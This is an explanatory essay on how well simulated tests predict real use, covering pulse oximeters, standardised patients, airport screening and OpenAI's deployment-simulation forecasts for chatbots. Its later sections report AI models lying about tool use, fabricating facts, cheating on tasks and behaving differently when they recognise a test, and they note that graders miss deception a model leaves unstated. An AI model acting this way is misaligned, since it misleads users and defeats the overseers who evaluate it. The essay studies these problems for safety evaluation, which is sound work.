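A *functional tester* is an electronic substitute for the patient's finger in a pulse oximeter. To imitate 90 per cent oxygen saturation, it produces the value of R that the manufacturer's curve converts to 90. If the display shows 90, the light sensor and the software are working. But the display will still show 90 if the curve is wrong for some patients, because the tester uses the same curve. Fluke Biomedical's *There's no such thing as a SpO2 simulator* says that no simulator can independently verify a pulse oximeter's accuracy, even though the company sells testers.

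The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes the same position in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), its draft advice to manufacturers. Citing the international standard ISO 80601-2-61, it calls functional testers "not suitable for evaluating SpO2 accuracy", where SpO2 is the oxygen level on the display. The testers may not reproduce everything about a living finger that affects the light. The FDA still recommends them for checking pulse rate, because the number of beats the tester produces is known. It also accepts them for checking whether a weak pulse changes the oxygen reading, though this test can't show whether the original reading was accurate.

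### Lowering volunteers' oxygen

Researchers test the reading itself by lowering the oxygen that healthy volunteers breathe. Open Critical Care's *Oxygen FAQ* describes how they reduce the oxygen in steps, wait 30 to 60 seconds at each level for it to settle, and draw blood from an artery, then draw a second sample 30 seconds later. A laboratory instrument measures the oxygen in the blood, and the researchers compare it with what the oximeter displayed when the sample was drawn. The FDA calls this a simulated setting too, because the shortage of oxygen is artificial, although the finger, skin and blood are real.

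The usual summary of the errors is their root mean square:

A = √(average of (oximeter reading − blood measurement)²)

The FDA draft recommends that A be below 3 percentage points. A device can meet that limit and still be seriously wrong for some people. Take an invented oximeter whose errors average zero for people with light skin, with a typical spread of 2 points. For people with dark skin, the spread is the same but the device reads 4 points too high on average. If 15 per cent of the measurements come from dark-skinned volunteers:

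A = √(0.85 × 2² + 0.15 × (4² + 2²)) = √6.4 ≈ 2.5

The device passes, and it could do so in a study that followed the FDA's 2013 guidance, which recommended at least two darkly pigmented volunteers or 15 per cent of the group, whichever was larger. Increasing the share to 25 per cent raises A only to 2.8, which also passes. Recruiting more dark-skinned volunteers doesn't solve the problem unless somebody looks at their results separately.

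### What hospital records showed

Hospitals sometimes take arterial blood from patients who are also wearing an oximeter, so their records contain many of the same comparisons. In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues (2020) checked how often patients with an acceptable oximeter reading of 92 to 96 per cent had an arterial oxygen saturation below 88 per cent, a condition called *occult hypoxemia*. At one hospital, this occurred in 11.7 per cent of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6 per cent of those from white patients. In a larger group of hospitals, the figures were 17.0 and 6.2 per cent.

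These records have weaknesses that laboratory tests avoid. The blood sample and the reading could be up to ten minutes apart, and the patients were ill, so their oxygen may have changed in between. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one company's devices, objects that Sjoding and colleagues combined readings from several manufacturers. The results therefore can't show which oximeters were inaccurate. Race is also only a rough guide to skin colour.

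But later studies suggest the same. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* examined patients on general wards in US veterans' hospitals. If a patient's oximeter had recently agreed with a blood test, a later normal reading offered some reassurance for a white patient but less for a Black patient. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concludes that occult hypoxemia is likely more common among Black patients. It found the evidence too limited for firm conclusions about how much the difference harms them.

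The laboratory method could already reveal the bias 15 years before Sjoding and colleagues published their results. Researchers reported in 2005 that some oximeters read too high for healthy dark-skinned volunteers, and later found the error was largest when blood oxygen was below 80 per cent. But the approval process did not require manufacturers to report the bias. Sleep Review describes a study of the summaries that the FDA publishes when it clears an oximeter for sale. Only 25 per cent of those since 2016 contained any term relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Some manufacturers may have tested a diverse group without mentioning it, but a doctor could not tell this from their summaries.

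The FDA's January 2025 draft would change this. It recommends at least 150 volunteers and 3,000 pairs of measurements, with at least a quarter of the volunteers in each of three skin-tone groups. The invented oximeter would fail both of the draft's separate limits on how far the average error may differ between groups: less than 3.5 points when blood oxygen is between 70 and 85 per cent, and less than 1.5 points above that.

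The draft is still not in force. The FDA listed the subject only as "under construction" in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that in October 2026 the agency moved the final version to its second-tier list for the 2027 fiscal year, which covers documents it will publish if resources permit. Even after the guidance is final, manufacturers could choose another approach, because FDA guidance isn't binding. ISO has already updated the international standard. The third edition of its *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), published in April, requires a larger, more diverse group of volunteers, a smaller overall error and a calculation of how bias differs by skin pigmentation.

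### Patients who are acting

A *standardised patient* is an actor trained to present the same medical problem in the same way to each doctor. If the doctors don't know which patient is the actor, the visit measures how they normally practise. Language models now simulate patients in tests of chatbots, but they can't visit a doctor in person.

*Comparison of Vignettes, Standardized Patients, and Chart Abstraction* (Peabody, Luck and colleagues, 2000) used actors to check two cheaper measures of the quality of care. The actors made 160 unannounced visits to 20 doctors at two clinics, posing as patients with problems such as back pain and diabetes. After each visit, the actor recorded which of the recommended questions, examinations and treatments it had included. The researchers also scored the medical records from the same visits and asked the doctors to work through written versions of the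 same cases.

According to the actors' reports, the doctors provided about 76 per cent of the recommended care. The estimate was about 71 per cent from the written cases and about 66 per cent from the medical records. The records probably gave the lowest figure because doctors don't write down everything they do. An assessment based on records alone would partly measure note-taking, and might reward a clinic for better paperwork.

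On average, the 20 doctors did slightly worse on the written cases than in the clinic, which is a little surprising because a doctor answering on paper has time to think. The similar averages are a good result for the written cases, but they don't establish that the cases correctly identify which doctors are weak, and 20 doctors are too few to settle that.

The actors' reports were the standard for the other two measures, but they have limits too. Actors can forget what a doctor asked. They can describe a pain but can't supply an abnormal blood sample, and they usually visit only once, so they provide little evidence about care that takes months. The doctors had also agreed to take part, so they knew an actor would come at some point, much as the LIGO researchers knew a signal might be false.

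### An imaging trial with no patients

At the other extreme, researchers at the FDA simulated a whole clinical trial, described in *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography Using an In Silico Imaging Trial* (Badano, Graff and colleagues, 2018). The trial, called VICTRE, compared ordinary mammograms with tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional picture. The team generated 2,986 virtual women with breasts of various sizes and densities, put artificial tumours or specks of calcium into some of them, and simulated X-rays passing through each one. A program then read the images in place of a radiologist.

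The team scored each method by its AUC, which is the chance that the reader gives a higher score to a random image with a lesion than to a random image without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. Tomosynthesis raised the AUC by about 0.06, and the gain was larger for tumours than for specks of calcium.

A trial with real patients and radiologists had already favoured tomosynthesis, and Badano and colleagues concluded that the simulated result was consistent with it. This is evidence of what driving-simulator researchers call relative validity, because both trials ranked the two methods in the same order. However, it covers only one comparison, and a random guess would have had a 50% chance of picking the right method. The human trial also came first, so the simulation reproduced a known result instead of predicting a new one.

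The AUC values themselves are harder to apply to a hospital, because the program knew where in the image a lesion might be and only had to decide whether one was there. A radiologist has to search the whole breast and can miss a tumour by never looking at it. If a new scanner made lesions clearer but also made searching slower or more tiring, this kind of test would probably overestimate its benefit.

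### Guns that are not in the bag

Airport screeners almost never see a bomb in the luggage they X-ray, so their employers can't learn from ordinary work whether they would notice one. *Threat image projection* tests them by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' real bags. A screener who reports the threat sees a message saying it was a test. If the screener lets the bag through, the system records a miss and notifies the screener.

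This measures each screener's sensitivity under real working conditions, including the usual queue, noise and boredom. Managers can also estimate false alarms from how often the screener stops ordinary bags, because almost all ordinary bags are harmless. But a single screener's score is imprecise. Someone who catches 40 of 50 simulated threats scores 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 67 to 89 per cent, so two colleagues with quite different scores may be equally good.

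Artificial images can make screeners' scores too high or too low. A computer that merges a picture of a gun with a picture of a bag may put the gun where no solid object would fit, or leave faint edges around it. Screeners who learn to notice such flaws will score well without getting better at finding guns. They may also recognise particular pictures if the library is small. But an inserted gun may be harder to see than a real one if it lands behind a dense object at an angle that no packed bag would produce.

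The test also changes how often threats appear, which affects how well people search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in 100 did. Regular false threats may therefore keep screeners more alert. That helps passengers while the system is on, but the scores would overstate how well the same screeners search without it.

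The score also doesn't measure whether the rest of the checkpoint works. Undercover testers carrying imitation weapons test more of it, much as standardised patients do in a clinic. In 2015, ABC News reported that such testers had got banned items past US airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. That figure includes failures by body scanners and hand searches, so it doesn't contradict a high score on inserted images.

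### Which parts were real?

| Test | Real | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler planets | Stars, telescope, noise, software | The dip in brightness |
| LIGO blind injection | Detectors, noise, analysts, decision to publish | The movement of the mirrors |
| Oximeter on an electronic tester | The oximeter | The finger and the blood |
| Oximeter on volunteers | The oximeter, finger and blood | The cause of the low oxygen |
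| Standardised patients | Doctor and clinic | The patient's illness |
| VICTRE | None of the patients, scans or readers | All of them |
| Threat image projection | Screener, bags and working conditions | The weapon |

How realistic a test is overall matters less than whether it includes the real source of the errors. An electronic tester that replaces the whole patient can still check a pulse rate well, but it can't reveal an error caused by skin because it has none. Tests on volunteers include real skin, but the error still went unreported when manufacturers averaged the results across all volunteers.

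On a ward, the distress detector's false alarms would most likely come from everyday events, such as a loud television or a resident who always frowns. Testers could include real events of this kind by running the detector on hours of ordinary recordings, with the residents' permission, and having an actor play a distressed resident at times that the staff don't know. They could then measure false alarms on real residents, provided somebody checked the recordings for real distress, but they would still be measuring the detector's sensitivity only on acted distress.

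## Do results from simulated conversations hold once an AI model is released?

OpenAI tests new versions of ChatGPT with a similar mixture of real and artificial material. It takes people's past conversations with an older model, has the unreleased model write the next reply, and counts how many of the new replies are harmful or dishonest. After release, it makes the same count on live conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls this method *deployment simulation* and reports how well the first count predicted the second.

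### A new reply to an old conversation

Suppose someone asked ChatGPT about a tax form last month and then asked it to look up the current rate. The tester deletes everything after the second request and has the new model answer it instead. A judge model, in this case GPT-5 Thinking with written instructions for each behaviour, then decides whether the answer shows a particular kind of misbehaviour. The share of answers it flags is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in that way after release.

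The users' messages are real, so researchers don't have to invent how a person writes, as they do when they build simulated users. But the users never see the new reply, so the simulation can't show how they would have reacted to it. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several further turns and found no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concern content, such as harassment, unsafe help with self-harm, and encouraging a user to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. The data came from about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026.

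All the conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and ChatGPT's Temporary Chats. People may well use Temporary Chats for their most sensitive problems, so the forecasts could be less accurate for those conversations.

### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

The team made most of its comparisons after the fact, but for GPT-5.4 it registered its forecasts in advance. It filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and filed a second set on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The main analysis uses the second set.

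The team measures error as a ratio:

error factor = larger of the two rates / smaller of the two rates

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error factor of 1.5 across the releases, with rare errors roughly ten times larger. If the live rate turned out to be 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been 15 or 6.7. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

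| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

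The rate of lying about tools more than tripled from one model to the next, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. This behavior was 21 times as common as forecast.

Nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were wrong by more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine were too low. A developer relying on them would have expected a safer model than the one released. For example, the forecast for emotional reliance was slightly below the old model's rate, but the rate after release was two and a half times the old one. Such errors create what Lambertenghi and colleagues, writing about driving tests, call false confidence.

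### Would last year's figures have done as well?

A forecaster with no simulation could assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Based on the published rates for GPT-5.4, this assumption would have been off by a median factor of about 1.5, the same as the simulation. The team also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and live rates across 60 comparisons, on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because some behaviours are over a hundred times more common than others in each of these models. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with live rates works out at about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the old model's rates.

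Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this assumption, but they report that the data do not support it. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours. Their formal test gives more weight to common behaviours, so the simulation's much worse result on fabricated facts almost cancelled out its much better result on lying about tools.

Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than the "no change" forecast on eight. The team emphasises this group because developers most need warning of large changes. They do, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change. The comparison also favours the simulation, since it includes only behaviours for which the "no change" forecast was wrong by at least a factor of 1.5. Compared with relying on last year's figures, using the simulation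 gives developers a chance of noticing a jump like the one in lying about tools, but also some false reassurance about other behaviours.

### Compared with difficult prompts

OpenAI's established tests include *Challenging Prompts*, a collection of real requests that had previously led a model to misbehave. The company still reports these tests, for example in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). They show how a model handles hard cases, but a 5 per cent failure rate on those cases does not imply the same rate in ordinary use.

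Williams and colleagues turned the test results into forecasts by fitting a line, for each behaviour, to the test scores and live rates of three earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, which covers help with crimes such as fraud, GPT-5.4 failed none of the difficult prompts, and the line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the live rate was 11.4. The simulation was closer than the line on six of the nine behaviours that both methods covered. However, a line fitted to only three models was unlikely to be very accurate.

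It is fairer to compare the methods only on whether they predicted the direction of change. Across three releases, 13 of the rates that both methods covered changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so for seven. Three of the six changes that the difficult prompts got wrong concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so they could not show a change in either direction.

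The simulation is probably better at predicting whether a behavior will become more or less common than at predicting its exact rate, because the team compares simulations of the new and old models, and an error that affects both alike largely cancels out.

There is only modest statistical evidence that the simulation gives more accurate rates than the difficult prompts. With the forecasts filed before release, a lead as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 13 per cent of the time. With the April forecasts, the figure was 0.6 per cent. Williams and colleagues then found they had made a mistake that weakened the difficult prompts' forecasts, and correcting it brought the figure to 4.7 per cent. Because they made the correction after seeing the results, they say nobody should treat this as confirmation.

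### Unfaithful tools or changed requests?

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, for example if a web search returns something different. It can also fail because people ask the new model for different things. To separate the two, the team took conversations from after GPT-5.4's release and simulated GPT-5.4's replies to those as well. That gives three rates, which fit together exactly:

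forecast / live rate = (simulated on old conversations / simulated on new conversations) × (simulated on new conversations / live rate)

In the first bracket, the model and the environment stay the same and only the conversations change, so it measures the effect of changed requests. In the second, the model answers the kind of requests it really received, so any difference comes from the simulated environment. If one bracket is 2 and the other is a half, the two errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right despite them. Williams and colleagues report that the errors did sometimes partly cancel.

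The largest errors came mainly from the environment. The team estimates that with a perfect environment, the worst remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. It suspects the main cause was that it generated the simulated replies with different software from the live service, which it says it has since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what people will ask. They can also run part of this check before a release by simulating the model already in use and comparing the results with its live rates.

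Changes in what people ask for could matter more with future models. The four models studied were closely related, and people probably used them in similar ways. If a new model could manage someone's finances, people would make requests that don't appear in any earlier conversation. Even a single model's misbehaviour rate often varied more from week to week than rates did between successive models, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations.

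### Coding agents with simulated tools

The environment is hardest to reproduce when a model uses tools as well as talking. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, reading files, running programs and contacting other computers, and each result affects what it does next. Testers can't safely give an unreleased model access to live systems, because it might delete or leak something, the kind of harm the test is supposed to predict.

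Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had worked with a coding agent based on GPT-5.4. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulating model the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a collection of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services.

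They then showed a judge model two endings of the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time without the extra material and 49.5 per cent of the time with all of it, which is close to chance. The team had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might still notice differences, although the team had strengthened the judge as well.

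The misbehaviour rates are better evidence. When Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 in its own old sessions, the rates were close to the real ones, though only just within the margin of error. However, the simulator could copy many of its answers from the original session. Those answers are less help when a new model takes a different route through the task, which is when an accurate forecast would be most useful. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the team does not report whether it did.

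### Can outsiders run the test?

Only OpenAI has access to its recent conversations, so the team repeated the test with public data to see how well outsiders could do. They used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a given behaviour 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

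Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, and the graders for dishonesty rely on it. When the graders didn't have that reasoning, the average error for dishonest behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. An outside auditor could therefore get a rough idea of which problems are common, but could easily misjudge which of two similar models behaves better.

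### The same grader on both sides

All these comparisons use the same graders before and after release. If the two counts agree, that is evidence that the simulated conversations resemble the live ones in whatever the grader responds to. It is not evidence that the grader is right. The rate that a grader reports depends on its own errors:

reported rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Here p is the true rate of the behaviour, s is the share of replies showing the behaviour that the grader catches, and f is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. If all three are the same in the simulation and in live use, the reported rates will match even if the grader is inaccurate.

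Suppose 40 in every 100,000 replies encourage emotional dependence, both in the simulation and after release. If a grader catches 20 of them and wrongly flags 30 harmless replies each time, it will flag 50 replies in both settings. The rate measured in the simulation will match the rate measured after release, even though the grader missed half the real cases and most of its flags were false.

For 15 of the 20 behaviours, the graders flagged fewer than 100 in 100,000 of GPT-5.4's live replies, so the rate of false flags must also be below that. But most of the flags could still be false, and the counts don't show how many cases the graders missed.

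A grader's blind spot could even make a worse model look better. The grader for fabricated facts looks for cases where the model's private reasoning indicates that a claim is untrue but the model presents it as true. If a new model invented facts just as often but stopped writing down its doubts, the reported rate would fall in both the simulation and live use, and the matching results would appear to confirm an improvement. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on models continuing to reason openly.

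The researchers say they reused graders "previously validated for OpenAI system cards", the safety reports OpenAI publishes with its models. They do not give the sensitivity or specificity of any grader. It would help to have a sample of simulated and real replies labelled by people who don't know which are which. Checking the flagged replies would be fairly easy, but missed cases are much harder to find. At the rate in the example, a reviewer would have to read about 5,000 unflagged replies to find one missed case. An easier way to estimate sensitivity would be to add replies with known faults, as astronomers add artificial planets to their data, though this would only measure sensitivity to the faults that someone thought to add.

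In November 2026, Transluce, an outside research organisation, announced a six-week project in which its staff will work inside OpenAI (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). They will examine how well the company's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and the exploiting of flaws in how a task is scored.

### Can a model tell that it is in a test?

Another advantage of old conversations over invented ones is that they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure how often GPT-5.2 recognised tests. In the most direct, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read a whole transcript and judged whether it came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations as evaluations, 5.1 per cent of simulated ones, and at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from every group of standard tests. It usually recognised tests by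 simple signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mislabelled mostly involved people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

This measures whether a model *can* recognise a test when asked. To find out whether it considers this unprompted, the team searched its private reasoning. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 0.018 per cent of real conversations and 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of tests designed to measure alignment. The third measure was *metagaming*, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario. A model can do this without deciding whether the scene is a test, for example by reasoning about what a grader would reward. Metagaming appeared in 0.12 per cent of real conversations and 62 to 76 per cent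 of the alignment tests. On all three measures, the results for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

In this comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model that takes over from an older one might detect that the earlier replies are not in its own style. Some evidence suggests this wasn't a serious problem for GPT-5.4. When it continued GPT-5.2's conversations, it mentioned being in an evaluation 2.7 times per 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in live use.

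### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, examined long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models made the right choice less often in the tests than in comparable real work, although people often assume that a model will behave better if it knows someone is testing it. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the test was about.

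Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, a commentary on the work, reports that one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, succeeded 92 per cent of the time when told that the test was about respecting warnings. When told that the same test was about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, it succeeded 18 per cent of the time. A plausible reason is that a model watching for hidden instructions may mistake a genuine warning for one and ignore it.

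Other evidence also suggests that a model's interpretation of a scene affects its behavior. *models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that Google's Gemini sometimes misbehaved more often when it reasoned that a scene was contrived, typically because it took the scene for a puzzle to solve by unconventional means or a simulation without consequences. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the open model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that a user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits.

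Some models behave better when they know they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent. Cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the result very tentative. The added line also partly reveals the purpose of the test, so it may have worked for the same reason as OpenAI's stated objectives.

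A tester therefore needs to know how often a model recognises a test, and how much and in which direction this changes its behaviour. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits and found signs in 43 per cent of them that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the model's safety report gives little or no indication of whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, so a reader can't tell which way to adjust the results.

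*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that monitors that read only a model's output will miss any test awareness the model doesn't state. Two of Williams and colleagues' three measures share this weakness because they rely on written reasoning. The third does not, but it shows only what a separate copy of the model concludes after reading the finished transcript.

Even a model that takes a simulated scene for real use can behave differently after release. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of a model that designs a company's computer security in a convincing test but is then deployed to do a different kind of security work. GPT-5.4's calculator hacking may be a real case of such a mismatch. The model almost never mentioned being in a test during the simulation, yet the forecast was wrong by a factor of 21, apparently because the simulated environment worked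 differently from the live one.

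## How much can be concluded about deployment from a simulated test?

OpenAI learned that its forecast of calculator hacking was wrong by releasing GPT-5.4 and counting how often it happened. A care home choosing a distress detector has to decide before anyone has made such a count. How much the home can conclude from simulated scenes depends partly on whether the detector passed or failed them.

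### Failures and passes

Suppose a developer claims that a detector recognises distress in any posture. If it misses most distressed people who sit upright, the claim is false, even if it detects distress well in people who slump. The claim may still be false if the detector catches nearly everyone in distress who sits upright, because real residents also lie in bed, turn their backs and sit behind other people.

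A fair scene contains what the measure should detect, in a form the measure will have to handle in deployment. Failing on a fair scene is evidence against the measure, but passing supports it only for similar cases.

How much a failure matters depends on how often such cases occur in deployment. Suppose the detector misses every distressed resident who turns away from the camera. Its sensitivity on a ward could still be 98 per cent if these residents make up 2 per cent of those in distress, but it can't exceed 50 per cent if they make up half.

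### Was the simulation at fault?

A developer whose detector fails can reply that the scene was unfair, and sometimes that is correct. For example, many of the simulated stunt turns described earlier probably failed because the car was still settling on its suspension when they began. But testers can check this reply, because it is a claim about the simulation.

If a detector failed on avatars, testers can ask people to judge the scenes and run the detector on video of actors, as suggested earlier. They can also remove the suspected fault and run the scenes again.

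The developer also has to apply the objection consistently. If the avatars are too unlike people for failures to count, successes shouldn't count either, unless there is reason to think the fault causes only failures. Some faults do bias results in one direction. In general, a failure is most convincing when the simulation is easier than reality, and a pass when it is harder. In the robot simulator where objects stick to the gripper, for example, a robot can hardly drop anything, so a pass is weak evidence of a good grip, but a drop would be strong evidence of a poor one.

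People can dismiss an unwelcome result too quickly even when they have a reason to doubt it. In January 2003, engineers used a computer model to estimate the damage from foam that had hit the space shuttle Columbia during launch. The model predicted damage extending all the way through the heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted this, partly because the model had overestimated damage in earlier tests. But the foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces in those tests, so the tests were a poor guide to the model's errors in this case.

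Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven people on board. The fatal hole was in the front edge of the wing, not in the tiles, so the model had not predicted the accident. Still, the engineers had no good way to rule out its warning by analysis alone. Some of them wanted pictures of the shuttle in orbit to check for damage directly, but managers did not pursue the request.

### From 95 per cent to 1.8 per cent

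Even a fair test gives a misleading impression if distress is much more common in the scenes than on the ward. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, and that both figures hold exactly in real use. This is what happens in 100,000 cases:

| | Half are true cases | 1 in 1,000 is a true case |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 45,000 | 90 |
| Non-cases flagged | 2,500 | 4,995 |
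| Share of flags that are right | 94.7% | 1.8% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. It flags 5 per cent of calm moments and 90 per cent of distressed ones, but calm moments are so much more common on the ward that carers would answer about 55 false alarms for every real one.

The detector flags 90 per cent of true cases of distress and 5 per cent of other cases, so a flag multiplies the odds of distress by 90/5, or 18. If the odds start at 1 to 1, they become 18 to 1. If they start at 1 to 999, they become 18 to 999, or about 1 to 55. We can measure that factor of 18 in a simulated test, but we have to measure the starting odds on the ward.

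Testers have good reason to make half of the scenes true cases, because with only one distressed resident per 1,000 scenes they would need a vast number of scenes to measure sensitivity. But it is a mistake to quote the resulting 95 per cent as the share of real alarms that will be right.

An alarm that is right 1.8 per cent of the time may still be useful if the response is minor, such as a robot asking "Are you okay?". If a second detector with the same accuracy also flags the resident, and the two detectors' errors are unrelated, the odds that the alarm is right rise to 324 to 999, a probability of about 24 per cent. The second detector would add much less if both react to a loud television. A single detector with the same sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.9 per cent for half of its flags to be right.

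All this assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the base rate changes. They may not, especially when a person does the detecting. The volunteers who searched for tools in cluttered pictures missed a far larger share of them when tools were rare.

### Correcting a count of flags

Managers may also want to know how common distress is, without caring which particular flags are right. They can't simply count the flags, because most would be false, but they can try to correct the count. The formula given earlier for an imperfect grader shows how the true rate produces the reported one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the reverse calculation in 1978:

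estimated true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the true rate is 0.1 per cent. With the detector above, 5.085 per cent of cases get a flag, and the correction recovers the right answer:

(0.05085 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.00085/0.85 = 0.1 per cent

Now suppose that the specificity was 95 per cent in the harness but is 94 per cent on the ward. The detector flags 6.084 per cent of cases there. A manager who still uses 95 per cent in the formula gets:

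(0.06084 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01084/0.85 = 1.3 per cent

An error of one percentage point in the specificity makes the estimate about 13 times too high. If the real specificity were 96 per cent, the formula would give minus 1.1 per cent, and the negative result would make the error obvious.

More scenes help only up to a point. With 1,000 calm scenes, the margin of error on a specificity of 95 per cent is about 1.4 points either way, which is too wide for this purpose. Narrowing it to 0.1 points would take about 180,000 calm scenes, and they would still measure specificity in the harness, not on the ward. It would be better to check a random sample of real cases.

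The correction works much better for common conditions. If 30 per cent of residents were distressed, the same error in specificity would give an estimate of 31 per cent. Even for rare conditions, managers can use the reported rate to follow changes over time, because a constant rate of false flags mostly cancels out when they subtract one month's figure from the next. That comparison could fail if something, such as a new television in the lounge, changed the rate of false flags.

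### No failures in 3,000 scenes

Developers sometimes report that a system passed every test. If the true failure rate is p and the scenes are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the rate at which such a perfect run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes all 3,000 scenes in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1 in 1,000 scenes. A system that fails at that rate would still pass all 3,000 about one time in 20.

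Car engineers use the same reasoning. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through an example from ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even though no part of the car has broken. An automatic emergency brake may react to something that isn't there, and the car behind may then run into it. The example requires such false alarms to be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. The distance to drive without a false alarm is:

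distance = −ln(α) / acceptable rate

Here α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is too dangerous. If α is 5 per cent, −ln(α) is about 3, so if one false alarm per million kilometres were acceptable, engineers would have to drive about 3 million kilometres without a false alarm.

As Betschinske and colleagues explain, a single false alarm means the system has failed the test. The engineers can't keep driving until the average looks better, because that would give a bad system extra chances to pass. Depending on how serious the fault is, they have to change the system and start again. They could choose in advance to allow one failure, but for a limit of 1 in 1,000, the test would then need about 4,700 scenes instead of 3,000.

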